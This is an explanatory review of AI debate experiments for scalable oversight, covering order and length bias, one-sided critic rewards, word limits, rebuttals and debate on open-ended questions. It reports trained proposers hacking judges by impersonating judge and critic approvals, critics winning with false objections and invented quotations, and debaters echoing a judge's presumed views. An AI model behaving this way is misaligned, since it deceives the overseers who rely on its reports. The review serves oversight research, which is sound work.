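In some cases, the stronger and weaker models had given different answers on their own, and the group chose one of those two answers. The group chose the stronger model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first, but only 58.8% when it spoke last. Over all questions, the group's accuracy was 68.8% when the stronger model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

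These debates have no judge. The models vote at the end, and they can change their answers after reading one another's. A stronger model that speaks last has already read two weaker answers and may abandon its own for one of them. When Xu and colleagues told it to be less agreeable, its answer prevailed 9.6 points more often and the group's accuracy rose by 1.6 points, even though it still spoke last. A debater with an assigned side can't switch answers, so the result is more relevant to panels of AI judges that discuss a case before voting, where the first judge to speak could influence the others.

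Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026) in which models wrote their views independently and the researchers varied the order in which others read them. Views read later had more influence. When models speak in turn, the order affects what they write as well as what they read last, so the two experiments measure different things.

### A jury that favoured the opposition

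In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), the opposition won 43 of 60 debates (71.7%), a result that looks like direct evidence that attackers win. Ten AI models debated six policy motions, such as whether the G20 countries should join a single carbon market instead of each running its own carbon tax. Six AI judges, two copies each of three models, read the debates, and the side with the higher total of the judges' confidence scores won.

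Nearly every model argued each side equally often, so the opposition probably didn't win just because it had stronger debaters. But nobody knows which side had the better case on each motion. If each of the six motions came up ten times and the opposition had the better case on four, a perfect jury would give it 40 wins out of 60, or 67%. The opposition's actual win rate of 71.7% could therefore come from any mix of correct and mistaken verdicts.

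The opposition also had to defend a position as well as attack one, because the researchers had rewritten the motions so that both sides had something to prove. Most motions set one policy against another. In the carbon debate, the opposition had to defend national carbon taxes. Four of the six motions proposed a new requirement or limit, so judges who were wary of new rules would have favoured the opposition regardless of how well it argued.

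Reading order might also have helped the opposition. Both sides wrote each round at the same time, so the opposition couldn't respond to the proposition's speech from the same round. But the judges' instructions listed the proposition's speech first in every round. If the transcripts followed the same order, judges who favoured whatever they read last would have seemed to favour the opposition.

Reversing the motions could separate these explanations. The proposition would argue for national carbon taxes and the opposition for the single market. If the opposition kept winning, its role or position would be helping it. If the side arguing for national taxes kept winning, the judges would be responding to the policy. Showing judges the same transcripts with the speeches in the opposite order would test the effect of reading order.

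Prasad and Nguyen don't trust their jury either. The judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of debates, and in seven they split three to three. The same debate could receive different verdicts, and in a trial run some models consistently favoured one side. They call the opposition's advantage unexplained and suggest that the judging or the debate format might be the cause. Their main findings, which are about debaters' overconfidence, don't rely on the jury's verdicts.

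### Seeing the AI's answer first

In a proposer-critic debate, the judge usually sees the proposer's answer before any objection. This order favours the proposer if people tend to stick with the first answer they see. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how people check an answer they have already seen from an AI, but without a critic to argue against it.

In the main experiment, 106 people answered 48 questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was right most of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as a sign that it was correct. People who also received a list of points to investigate,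 written by GPT-4, did no better overall.

In an earlier experiment that was closer to debate, 192 people answered questions with the help of an AI chatbot, and half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Those who read the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who didn't and 75% for the AI alone. The arguments had no clear effect on overall accuracy.

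The longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI. People who read them did better on questions where the AI was wrong, but the probabilities they gave for their answers were less accurate overall. This is some evidence that hearing the other side weakens people's attachment to the AI's answer, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a critic who attacks a correct answer.

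### What each remedy removes

Researchers have three standard ways to keep order and length from deciding debates.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising or swapping the order in which the judge reads the two sides | Either side's average advantage from being read first or last | Individual verdicts that depend on reading order |
| Having both sides write each round at the same time | The advantage of seeing the opponent's latest speech before writing | The effect of reading order on the judge |
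| Limiting the length of speeches | Much of the advantage of writing more | Jargon, faulty reasoning and misleading emphasis |

Swapping the order makes the contest fair, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. Suppose a judge reads 100 debates in both orders. It picks the true side both times in 60 debates, the false side both times in 20, and whichever side it reads first in the other 20. The judge is right 80% of the time when it reads the true side first and 60% when it reads it second. A random order favours neither side and gives 70% accuracy, but the verdict still depends on reading order in 20 debates. An experimenter who runs both orders can identify those debates and treat them as undecided. The judge is right in 75% of the remaining 80.

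Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that AI judges often preferred an answer because of its position, and more so in debate than in other formats. Running every debate in both orders made the results less noisy but didn't change the judges' average preference for one position. The researchers concluded that randomising the order was enough. Randomising is reasonable for comparing formats, but it doesn't show which individual verdicts would change if the order were reversed.

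Randomising the speaking order can also hide a large difference between the results in the two orders, which Kovařík and Carey proposed as a warning sign. Experimenters should therefore still report how often the side arguing for the truth won in each position.

Length can mislead researchers as well as judges. Khan and colleagues' AI judge preferred longer arguments, so in early experiments they couldn't tell whether a change to the rules or prompts had improved the debates or only made the arguments longer. A word limit reduces this problem, but debaters can still fill the space with jargon, and a debater explaining a complicated truth may need more words than one telling a simple lie.

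Carro and colleagues used all three remedies. Their debates were short and simultaneous, and each came in two versions with the sides in opposite orders. People were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, while those who heard from a single consultant didn't improve. Position and length are therefore unlikely to explain the gain, though the true side may still have had a more convincing style. AI judges varied more. In one set of tests, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% for GPT-5.2 but fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, although the fall could be due to chance.

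These remedies suit assigned-sides debates better than proposer-critic ones. A critic needs to see an answer before attacking it, so the two sides can't write their opening speeches at the same time, and a judge who hasn't read the answer can make little sense of an objection to it. The designer can still limit the length of speeches, have both sides write later rounds simultaneously and decide who gets the last word.

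## Whether rules can stop a trained critic from winning with false objections

In the training experiment on MATH problems, the critic learned to attack correct solutions under rules that rewarded it only when a solution was rejected and let it speak last. If a trained critic behaves better under different rules, the attacker's advantage comes from the rules rather than from debate itself. The best test so far is the 2026 Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, which kept the one-sided reward but strictly limited how much the critic could write.

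### The Google DeepMind experiment

One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged. The problems came from a private collection resembling the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students. The judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that and overtook the judge after a little training.

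In both the two-turn form and the longer form with a rebuttal, the proposer earned *r*, its share of the judge's votes, and the critic earned 1 − *r*. Both debaters could reason privately before writing. Critiques and rebuttals were limited to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and debaters lost reward in proportion to any excess. Solutions had no word limit. The judge was told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in a correct solution.

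In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the experiment that accuracy also collapsed. In the MATH experiment, by contrast, the proposer kept improving while the judge got worse. A judge that rejects nearly every answer gives the proposer little to learn from, but that alone would stop accuracy from improving, not make it collapse. The collapse suggests that the judge had started to favour wrong answers, or that learning to write long critiques had made the shared model worse at solving problems.

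The post says the critic has a "clear advantage" with the current judge. The critic sees the solution before attacking and can tailor its attack to it, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever attack comes. Kenton and colleagues partly welcome this because it pushes the proposer to write an overwhelmingly convincing solution.

With the limits in place, the judge's Matthews coefficient stayed stable for much longer than it did without a critic, and the proposer's accuracy rose to a peak and stayed there. Without a critic, accuracy peaked early and then fell as the proposer learned to hack the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained passages impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge accepted one solution that gave 128 as the answer to a counting puzzle whose right answer is 704, and that included made-up remarks from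 the judge and a critic approving its logic. The judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during training.

### How much of the gap the critic closed

The table shows the best accuracy the proposer reached on held-out problems.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, without a critic | 72.63% | 3 |
| Judge, with a critic | 74.74% | 4 |
| Answer key | 77.30% | 1 |

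Training on the answer key shows roughly how well the proposer could have done with a perfect judge. The share of the gap that the critic closed is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

The 45% share represents a difference of only 2 points and depends on a single run with the answer key. If the true value for that run were 75.85%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues also calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but say this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

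They consider the steady accuracy after the peak more important than the extra 2 points. A developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so can't stop training at the right moment.

A difference in training makes this result harder to interpret. To keep the two-player runs stable, the researchers used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. The proposer had therefore changed less by any given step, which may explain part of the delay in hacking. Slower training probably isn't the whole explanation, because the proposer seemed to have finished learning. When the researchers matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, the critic stopped improving after about 25% of the steps and the proposer after about 40%. A run without a critic at the same low learning rate would show whether the lower rate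 explains the delay.

### What a short critique can do

In one published debate, the critic pointed out a flaw that the judge could verify, which was the hope behind the 2018 proposal. The task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. The proposer worked out that one of the sums couldn't be below about 3.62, then assumed it could equal that. The critic objected that at this value an equation that needed three real solutions had only one. The judge confirmed this by noticing that the three solutions would all have to be equal, which would make the sum exactly 3. It rejected the answer without finding the right one. The proposer's answer was about 15.86 and the true minimum is about 15.97, so a judge comparing the answer with a rough estimate would probably have accepted it.

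In another debate, the proposer correctly found the two values of *x* for which three logarithms form a geometric sequence. The critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself about sequences that start with zero. The proposer had dealt with that case separately, and the judge dismissed the objection after working through the algebra.

With a limit of 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, though the proposer's accuracy held up.

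Kenton and colleagues say the word limits stopped the critic from exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Limits probably also help by leaving room for fewer false objections, each of which is another chance to fool the judge. But some real errors take more than 150 words to explain, so a critic who finds one may have to leave out the part that would have convinced the judge.

### Why the instruction to be honest did not last

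The critic's default prompt described it as an "Honest Broker" whose main duty was to the truth, and described misleading the judge as a direct failure of its role.

The reward explains why this wore off. During training, the model writes several critiques of the same solution, and critiques that earn more become more likely. If the solution is correct, a critique that says so will probably leave the proposer with all eight votes and earn nothing, while a quibble that wins one vote earns 0.125. The prompt affects the critic's behaviour at first, but every such comparison trains the critic to follow it less.

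The researchers also instructed a proposer to give wrong answers. At first it complied, and in one solution it even wrote that it was supposed to give a wrong answer. In the runs without a critic, it learned to ignore the instruction about a fifth of the way through training. With or without a critic, it eventually reached about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with ordinary instructions. Reward overrode a harmful instruction to the proposer as well as a good one to the critic, so a developer who wants an honest critic has to reward honesty.

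Kenton and colleagues chose to allow false objections, so a critic that lies is still doing its job. They compare the critic to a motivated lawyer who argues a case as forcefully as possible whatever the facts, and they keep only the proposer's first response when the model is in use. They were still disappointed by how the critic argued. For instance, it demanded that the judge reject a solution for its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

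### Giving the proposer a reply

Letting the proposer rebut the critic made no difference with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already reliable. It helped the weakened judge, which had no private reasoning, had fewer than fifty words for its verdict, and was much easier to hack. The weakened judge's verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the proposer could also reply. With the rebuttal, the proposer's accuracy under the weakened judge nearly matched its accuracy under the standard judge without a rebuttal.

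In one of these debates, the proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic urged the judge to look very carefully at a derivative but named no error, which gave a judge with fifty words little to work with. The proposer replied by restating the derivative and explaining what it proved, and the judge accepted the answer.

On balance, rebuttals made the weakened judge more accurate, perhaps because the critic bluffed so often that there was a lot to correct. They could just as easily have made the judge too accepting, since the proposer earns the same reward for defending a wrong answer as for a right one. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals barely helped their better judges, but their debaters were untrained.

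### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

An alternative is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict. This requires an answer key, so it wouldn't work on the tasks debate is meant for. It does show whether a critic can learn to be useful at all. Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and used the answer key to train two critics, one rewarded for correctly saying whether the solution was right and the other rewarded when the judge gave the right verdict after reading its critique.

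The first critic learned to classify solutions accurately, but the second improved only slowly, even though it was the same kind of model working on the same problems. The second critic could presumably learn which solutions were wrong, so the difficulty seems to be persuading the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may be too hard to sway. If a judge votes the same way seven times in eight whatever the critic writes, a good critique gets hardly more reward than a bad one.

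This is discouraging for any rule meant to make critics honest. An honest critic does little to help the judge if it can't get its point across, and some of the skills that persuade this judge work equally well for a lie.

### Why the MATH experiment turned out worse

The two training experiments rewarded the critic in essentially the same way, and both produced critics that objected to nearly everything. In the MATH experiment the judge rejected correct answers more and more often, but in the Google DeepMind experiment the judge stayed about as accurate as before. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

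The limits on length favoured different sides. The MATH experiment's limit of 768 tokens, roughly 500 words, was tight for the proposer but ample for the critic. The DeepMind rules let the proposer write freely and restricted only what came afterwards.

The DeepMind judge was also better suited to its task, because it could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and reasoned at length, so it could often recognise a false objection. When the researchers removed that reasoning, their critic also began to invent quotations and win with them. A strong judge isn't a complete defence, though, since false rejections rose slowly in the MATH experiment even when the judge was as capable as the debaters.

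A third difference is how often the proposer was wrong. Kenton and colleagues think the model in the MATH experiment could already solve most of the problems, which leaves a critic few real errors to find. Suppose a critic wins 90% of the time when there is a real error and 10% of the time when it has to invent one. If 65 of 100 solutions are correct, it wins about 32 debates by pointing out real errors and 6 or 7 by inventing them. If 95 are correct, it wins 4 or 5 with real errors and 9 or 10 with invented ones. Two-thirds of its reward then comes from false objections, and training will improve whatever earns the reward. The same problem would arise in a successful debate run, because the proposer makes fewer errors as it improves.

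Speaking order explains less of the difference between the two teams' results. In the MATH experiment, the critic could use its trick of agreeing first and attacking in its final turn only in the four-turn form. The DeepMind team's longer form gave the proposer the final turn. But both teams also ran a two-turn form in which the critic spoke last, and the judge's verdicts got worse for only one of them.

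Kenton and colleagues also measured the judge differently. They report the Matthews coefficient instead of separate rates for false acceptances and false rejections, so a fall in false acceptances could hide a moderate rise in false rejections.

The two experiments differed in too many ways for a comparison to show which change mattered most. The DeepMind team's preliminary runs are more informative because they kept the models and the one-sided reward the same, and lifting the word limit was enough to let the critic dominate. This is good evidence that rules can determine whether attacking is a winning strategy, but weaker evidence that the problem is solved, since a longer run or a more capable critic might find a way to win with false objections in 50 words.

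### Selecting critiques instead of training a critic

Training runs are expensive, so researchers can try only a few sets of rules. Arcadia Alignment's simulation compares them more cheaply by selecting among ready-made solutions and critiques, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged every pair by answering "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct. The score was the probability it gave to "yes".

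The selection method is called best-of-*n*. It draws *n* items at random from a pool, putting each one back, and keeps the one with the highest score. In a pool of *N*, the item that ranks *i*th from the bottom is kept with probability

(*i*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*i* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

A larger *n* stands for more training. The method is nested because it first selects critiques that lower the judge's score, then uses the resulting scores to select solutions.

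Here is a small example with one correct solution, one wrong solution and two critiques of each. The entries are the judge's scores.

| | No critique | First critique | Second critique | Ordinary critic | Optimised critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.475 |
| Wrong solution | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The ordinary critic picks either critique with equal probability, so its column is an average. The optimised critic uses best-of-2, so it picks the more damaging critique three times in four. A proposer that also uses best-of-2 picks the higher-scoring solution three times in four. Without a critic, the wrong solution scores higher, so the proposer is right 25% of the time. With the ordinary critic, the correct solution scores higher, so the proposer is right 75% of the time. The optimised critic widens the gap between the scores but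 doesn't change their order, so accuracy stays at 75%.

If the second critique of the wrong solution had been less effective, with a score of 0.35, optimising the critic would have changed which solution was ahead. The wrong solution would have led by 0.525 to 0.50 with the ordinary critic, but the correct one would have led by 0.475 to about 0.44 with the optimised critic.

The real experiment used up to best-of-20 for solutions and best-of-10 for critiques, on three kinds of task. LiveCodeBench consists of programming contest problems, and ARC-AGI-1 is an earlier version of the grid puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. For miniF2F-Lean, the proposer had to write a proof in Lean, and the judge had to predict whether Lean would accept it. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 usually failed but sometimes solved.

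Selecting solutions on the judge's score alone raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points, but on the programming problems it lowered accuracy while raising the judge's approval. Adding a critic reversed the drop in accuracy and also reduced judge hacking on the Lean proofs. Optimising the critic made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs, where the judge also became more willing to accept whatever it read. Lean was also the only task on which the proposer did better with extra reasoning than with a debate of the same total length. The researchers don't explain why the rebuttal lowered accuracy on Lean. One plausible reason is that replies about Lean proofs are harder to check. A judge can follow a reply that traces a program on a particular input or points to particular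 cells in a grid. But Lean proofs consist of commands whose effects depend on a large library, and a judge who can't run them has little to go on except how confident the explanation sounds. The prompts also forbade the proposer to concede, so it firmly defended every bad proof.

### What optimised critiques look like

Results varied widely between questions, which the averages don't show. Selecting stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems, mostly because those critiques contained a specific input on which the program failed. On another problem, no critique contained such an input, and selecting the most persuasive ones lowered accuracy.

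One of the successes is less reassuring than it looks. The task was to find the average number of steps a random walk needs to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula that happened to fit the problem's sample. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small networks, concluded that the formula was "accidentally" right each time, and left the judge's score at 0.59. In a stronger critique, the critic chose a network with two arms of length one, said that the right answer was 4 and the formula gave 6, and brought the score down to 0.

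Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. The formula does fail on that network, but the winning critique miscalculated the answer, and the judge believed the wrong number. The right answer is 5, because the walk reaches one end in one step and then needs four more on average to reach the other. The weak critique had tried the same network and wrongly calculated 6, so it missed the error. Selecting on the judge's score had found a critique that stated a definite number, which happened to lead to the right verdict.

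The debaters in this study also had no private reasoning, to keep costs down. Critics often raised several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw, and by then the judge had good reason to doubt them. Kenton's critics could discard their mistaken objections in private.

The simulation may not have reproduced whatever made a trained critic necessary in Kenton's runs, where a fixed critic was no better than no critic. It selects solutions separately for each question, so it can't produce a trick that works on all of them. In Kenton's runs, learning to please the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics did, presumably because a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many problems. A proposer that has learned to impersonate the judge on every problem may need a critic that has learned to point this out.

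According to a follow-up comment on the post, most of the gain from having many critiques came from averaging the judge's score over several ordinary ones, which reduces the effect of any one misleading critique. Picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. If that holds in training, a developer could do better by generating more critiques of each solution than by making the critic more aggressive.

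### Penalties, closing statements and draws

The table compares the main rules that researchers have proposed or tried.

| Rule | Result in the two mathematics training experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short word limit for the critic | Judge stayed accurate | Some real errors take longer to explain |
| Proposer replies last | Helped a weakened judge, no gain with the standard one | Also helps defend wrong answers |
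| Draws allowed | No better than having no critic, in preliminary runs | Critic may settle for a draw instead of searching |
| Penalty for false objections | Not tested | Someone has to recognise them |
| Simultaneous closing statements | Not tested | Critic still sees the solution first |

A penalty for failed objections gives the critic a reason not to bluff, because a failed bluff then scores worse than conceding. Suppose the critic gains 1 if the judge believes its objection, loses *c* if the judge doesn't, and gets 0 for conceding. Objecting then has a better expected score than conceding only if the chance of being believed is above *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 1, that threshold is 50%. If the judge believes 60% of true objections and 30% of false ones, the critic will raise true objections and concede when it has only false ones.

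But the threshold depends on what the judge believes, not on what is true. If training teaches the critic to phrase false objections so that the judge believes 55% of them, the critic again gains by making them. If a weaker judge believes only 45% of true objections, the critic does best by staying silent about real errors. The slow progress of Kenton's truth-telling critic suggests that this second problem could be serious. In a version proposed by the MATH experiment's team, the proposer identifies the false objections. The proposer would then have a reason to call every objection false, so the judge would still have to decide which ones are.

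Simultaneous closing statements would stop a critic from saving its attack for a turn that nobody can answer. They would not help in the two-turn form, which has no closing statements and where the critic attacked everything.

Prover-estimator debate changes the critic's job more radically, because it rewards the estimator for accurate probabilities rather than for rejections. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models under a version of these rules, using long-context reasoning tasks with checkable answers.

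### Replacing the attack with an attempt to agree

Another way to stop false objections is to remove the reward for objecting. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that two AI advisers with different answers try to settle their disagreement before the judge decides. In each turn, both advisers identify the claim their disagreement depends on, reconsider their confidence, and either keep their answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or after five turns.

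The researchers compared this with debates in which neither adviser could change sides. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which only one of the two advisers started with the right answer. The table gives the judges' average accuracy, and the last column shows how often the better adviser was right on its own.

| Advisers | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better adviser alone |
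|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |

Over both pairs of advisers, disagreement resolution scored 62.1% and debate scored 49.2%. Debate also did worse than showing the judge both advisers' arguments without replies. But always trusting the better adviser would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than disagreement resolution. With the first pair, showing the arguments without replies worked better than either debate or disagreement resolution.

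The judge contributed very little. The advisers agreed on at least 96% of questions, and the judge, GPT-4o mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how often the advisers agree on the right answer, which explains why its advantage varies with the judge. A judge with no relevant ability is right half the time when choosing between two answers after a debate. If the advisers agree on the right answer 60% of the time, that judge gains 10 points by accepting their answer, while a judge who would have picked the right side in 70% of debates loses 10. When judges were compared using the first pair of advisers, the weakest gained 6.3 points from disagreement resolution, while the two stronger groups lost 3.7 and 2.8 points.

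Jiang and colleagues didn't train the advisers, and they assume the advisers are honest. They warn that advisers can agree on a wrong answer, which the judge will almost certainly accept. Training would make this more likely if it rewarded both advisers whenever the judge accepted their joint answer, because neither would have any reason to reopen a question once they agreed. A critic rewarded for objecting will raise many false objections, but it will at least keep looking for valid ones.

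## Whether the findings hold where there is no answer key

Researchers test debate on mathematics and code, where they can mark the answers, but they mainly want to use it on questions that have no answer key. Elasky and colleagues name research proposals and experimental plans as their long-term target, and Kenton and colleagues list open-ended research and value judgements among the tasks that most need such methods. On these questions, the judge has to decide how much an objection matters as well as whether it is true.

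A program that fails on a valid input is wrong even if the rest of it is good, but a research plan with too few participants may still be worth carrying out. The proposer can agree that there are too few and reply that recruiting more would cost too much, and neither side has made a mistake. If the debate is about someone who must either break a promise or break the law, each debater has a true objection to the other's answer.

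Suppose half of all plans are good, and a critic could truthfully say "too few participants" about 90% of the good plans and 95% of the bad ones. If the critic raises this objection whenever it applies, a judge who hears it should lower the chance that the plan is good from 50% to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95) ≈ 48.6%

If an objection applied to 20% of good plans and 60% of bad ones, it would lower the chance that a plan is good from 50% to 25%. A failing input lowers the chance that a program is correct to zero, because no correct program has one. To weigh an objection to a plan, the judge therefore needs to know how often good plans have the same weakness, and may not learn this from the debate.

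When the debate is about a plan, the critic no longer has to invent flaws, because nearly every plan has real weaknesses and the critic can present any of them as fatal. Checking that the weakness exists won't protect the judge from this exaggeration, and a penalty for false objections won't deter the critic. But proving a flaw is no longer the critic's surest way to win, because the proposer can admit a weakness without losing. Which side gains depends on the judge, who will usually side with the critic if any serious weakness is enough to reject a plan, and with the proposer if rejection requires proof that the plan will fail.

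Making the critic defend a rival plan might help, because the judge could then compare the two plans' weaknesses. Neither side would gain much by calling a weakness fatal if both plans shared it. This approach doesn't work when the question is whether one thing is good enough, such as whether an AI system is safe to release.

### When every piece of evidence is sound

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, examine this problem in AI safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and fuzzy if reasonable experts may disagree. Debate can break a fuzzy question into smaller ones, but some of these remain matters of judgement, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about another. Bowkis and colleagues think this is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the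 whole, but nobody knows how often that is true.

Combining the parts is also difficult. Suppose four papers each report a result that is three times as likely if an AI system is safe as if it is not. A judge who starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent will reach 81/82, or about 99%. If all four rely on the same doubtful assumption, together they may be little stronger as evidence than one paper, which would justify only 75%. A critic can point out the shared assumption, but the judge still has to choose a number between 75% and 99%. The papers may contain no errors, in which case the critic has no false step to show the judge.

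A debater can also mislead a judge by how they present truthful evidence. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debate can reach the right verdict from accurate statements and still leave the judge with an interpretation that one debater chose strategically. That interpretation may influence the judge's later decisions.

### Contested claims with known answers

Some questions have answers that experts can establish but many people dispute. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 121 claims about COVID-19, including one that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles, so the researchers could still measure accuracy.

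They recruited 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o argued both sides in each debate and one side in each consultancy, where the side it argued was correct about half the time. It had reference sources to cite, and judges could ask questions during the three rounds. Judges recorded an answer before and after each of the 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

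| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

After debates, both mainstream and sceptical judges had moved towards the truth by about 7 points. Debate's lead over consultancy was about 15 points for mainstream judges but less than 5 for sceptical judges, and the smaller lead could be due to chance.

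The two groups started with nearly the same accuracy, so judges' general views were little help in predicting whether they would be right on a particular claim. The study is therefore a better test of whether people give up a wrong answer than of whether they abandon their side.

The opponent in a debate helped mainly by stopping a misleading adviser from talking judges out of answers they already had right. In the published figures, judges who started with the right answer abandoned it in about 15% of debates but 31% of consultancies, while those who started with a wrong answer corrected it about 45% of the time in both formats.

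In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, judges switched their answer in about 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, which seems to contradict the paper's claim that judges often resisted. When the judge was right and the consultant was wrong, about half the judges gave in. These judges were easily persuaded, and debate helped by having someone argue the other side.

Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence. Judges also remained overconfident. Their Brier score, which measures the error in stated probabilities (lower is better), was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who was right 70% of the time and always claimed 70% confidence would score 0.21.

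AI judges sometimes moved further towards the belief they had been assigned. In part of a 2026 study, Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic. Among Claude Sonnet 4 judges given the false belief, accuracy fell from 13.1% before debate to 8.1% afterwards, while among those given the true belief it rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Among Gemini 2.5 Pro judges given the false belief, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if they heard strong enough reasons, so some may have been role-playing rather than failing to change their minds.

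### Questions with no right answer

Carro's group had earlier tried debate on questions with no correct answer, in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025). They collected 300 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion, such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. They asked four AI models each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model's answer changed, which left 145.

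The four models debated one another, sometimes arguing for their own view and sometimes against it, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The researchers measured how often each debater won instead of accuracy, and gave it Elo ratings for arguing with and against its own view. They also had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare the quality of each debater's arguments for opposite sides.

All four models had higher ratings when they argued for what they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model would have the same advantage when arguing for a false claim it sincerely believed, so the result doesn't show that debate favours true claims.

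The judge's own views may also be a simpler explanation. The judge chose the same side of a question in 84.5% of its verdicts on simultaneous debates, even though the researchers varied the debaters, swapped their sides and reversed the reading order. The lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues conclude that the judge's views probably played a large part. If the debaters shared those views, as models with similar training often do, a debater arguing for its own view was usually also arguing for the judge's. Looking only at questions where the debater and judge disagreed would show whether sincerity helps by itself.

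GPT-5-chat, however, gave higher ratings to the arguments that debaters wrote against their own views. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they cited more evidence and attacked the opponent more. Debaters were therefore more likely to win with the arguments that GPT-5-chat rated lower. Without an answer key, researchers can't tell whether winning or rated quality is the better guide to the truth.

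In some runs, Carro and colleagues also let a debater choose its side after reading a description of a judge likely to reject the debater's own view. The models often switched to the judge's presumed side, and they switched much less often when they had no description. If training rewards a proposer for winning such debates, it may learn to repeat the judge's opinions. An answer key would expose this judge hacking on a mathematics problem, but moral questions have no answer key, so the repeated opinions would look like good answers.

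### Agreement as a substitute for an answer key

When researchers can't mark the answers, agreement between judges doesn't show that they weighed the arguments. The verdicts in the subjective debates were highly consistent, but a judge that ignored the debaters and always voted for its own opinion would be perfectly consistent.

Panels of judges have a similar problem. In Carro's 2026 experiments, people's votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3% of the time after a debate, up from 45.8% before it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. In discussions among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. Requiring the three to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Unanimity among copies of one model is weak evidence that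 they are right, though more varied panels handled discussion better. Collecting each judge's vote before any discussion is safer.

Judges can also differ about what makes a criticism useful. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havránek and Iršová (2026) asked researchers to rank three AI reports on a paper they had written. The 44 papers were economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. One report came from a single pass by one model, and the other two from tools in which several AI agents debated the paper. The researchers preferred the single-pass report, although one of the debate tools had processed about thirty times as much text. An AI judge would have ranked that tool's report first instead. The researchers were ranking usefulness, so they may have undervalued correct criticism that was unwelcome.

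In *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge when AI models reviewed research for hidden flaws.

### Which findings carry over

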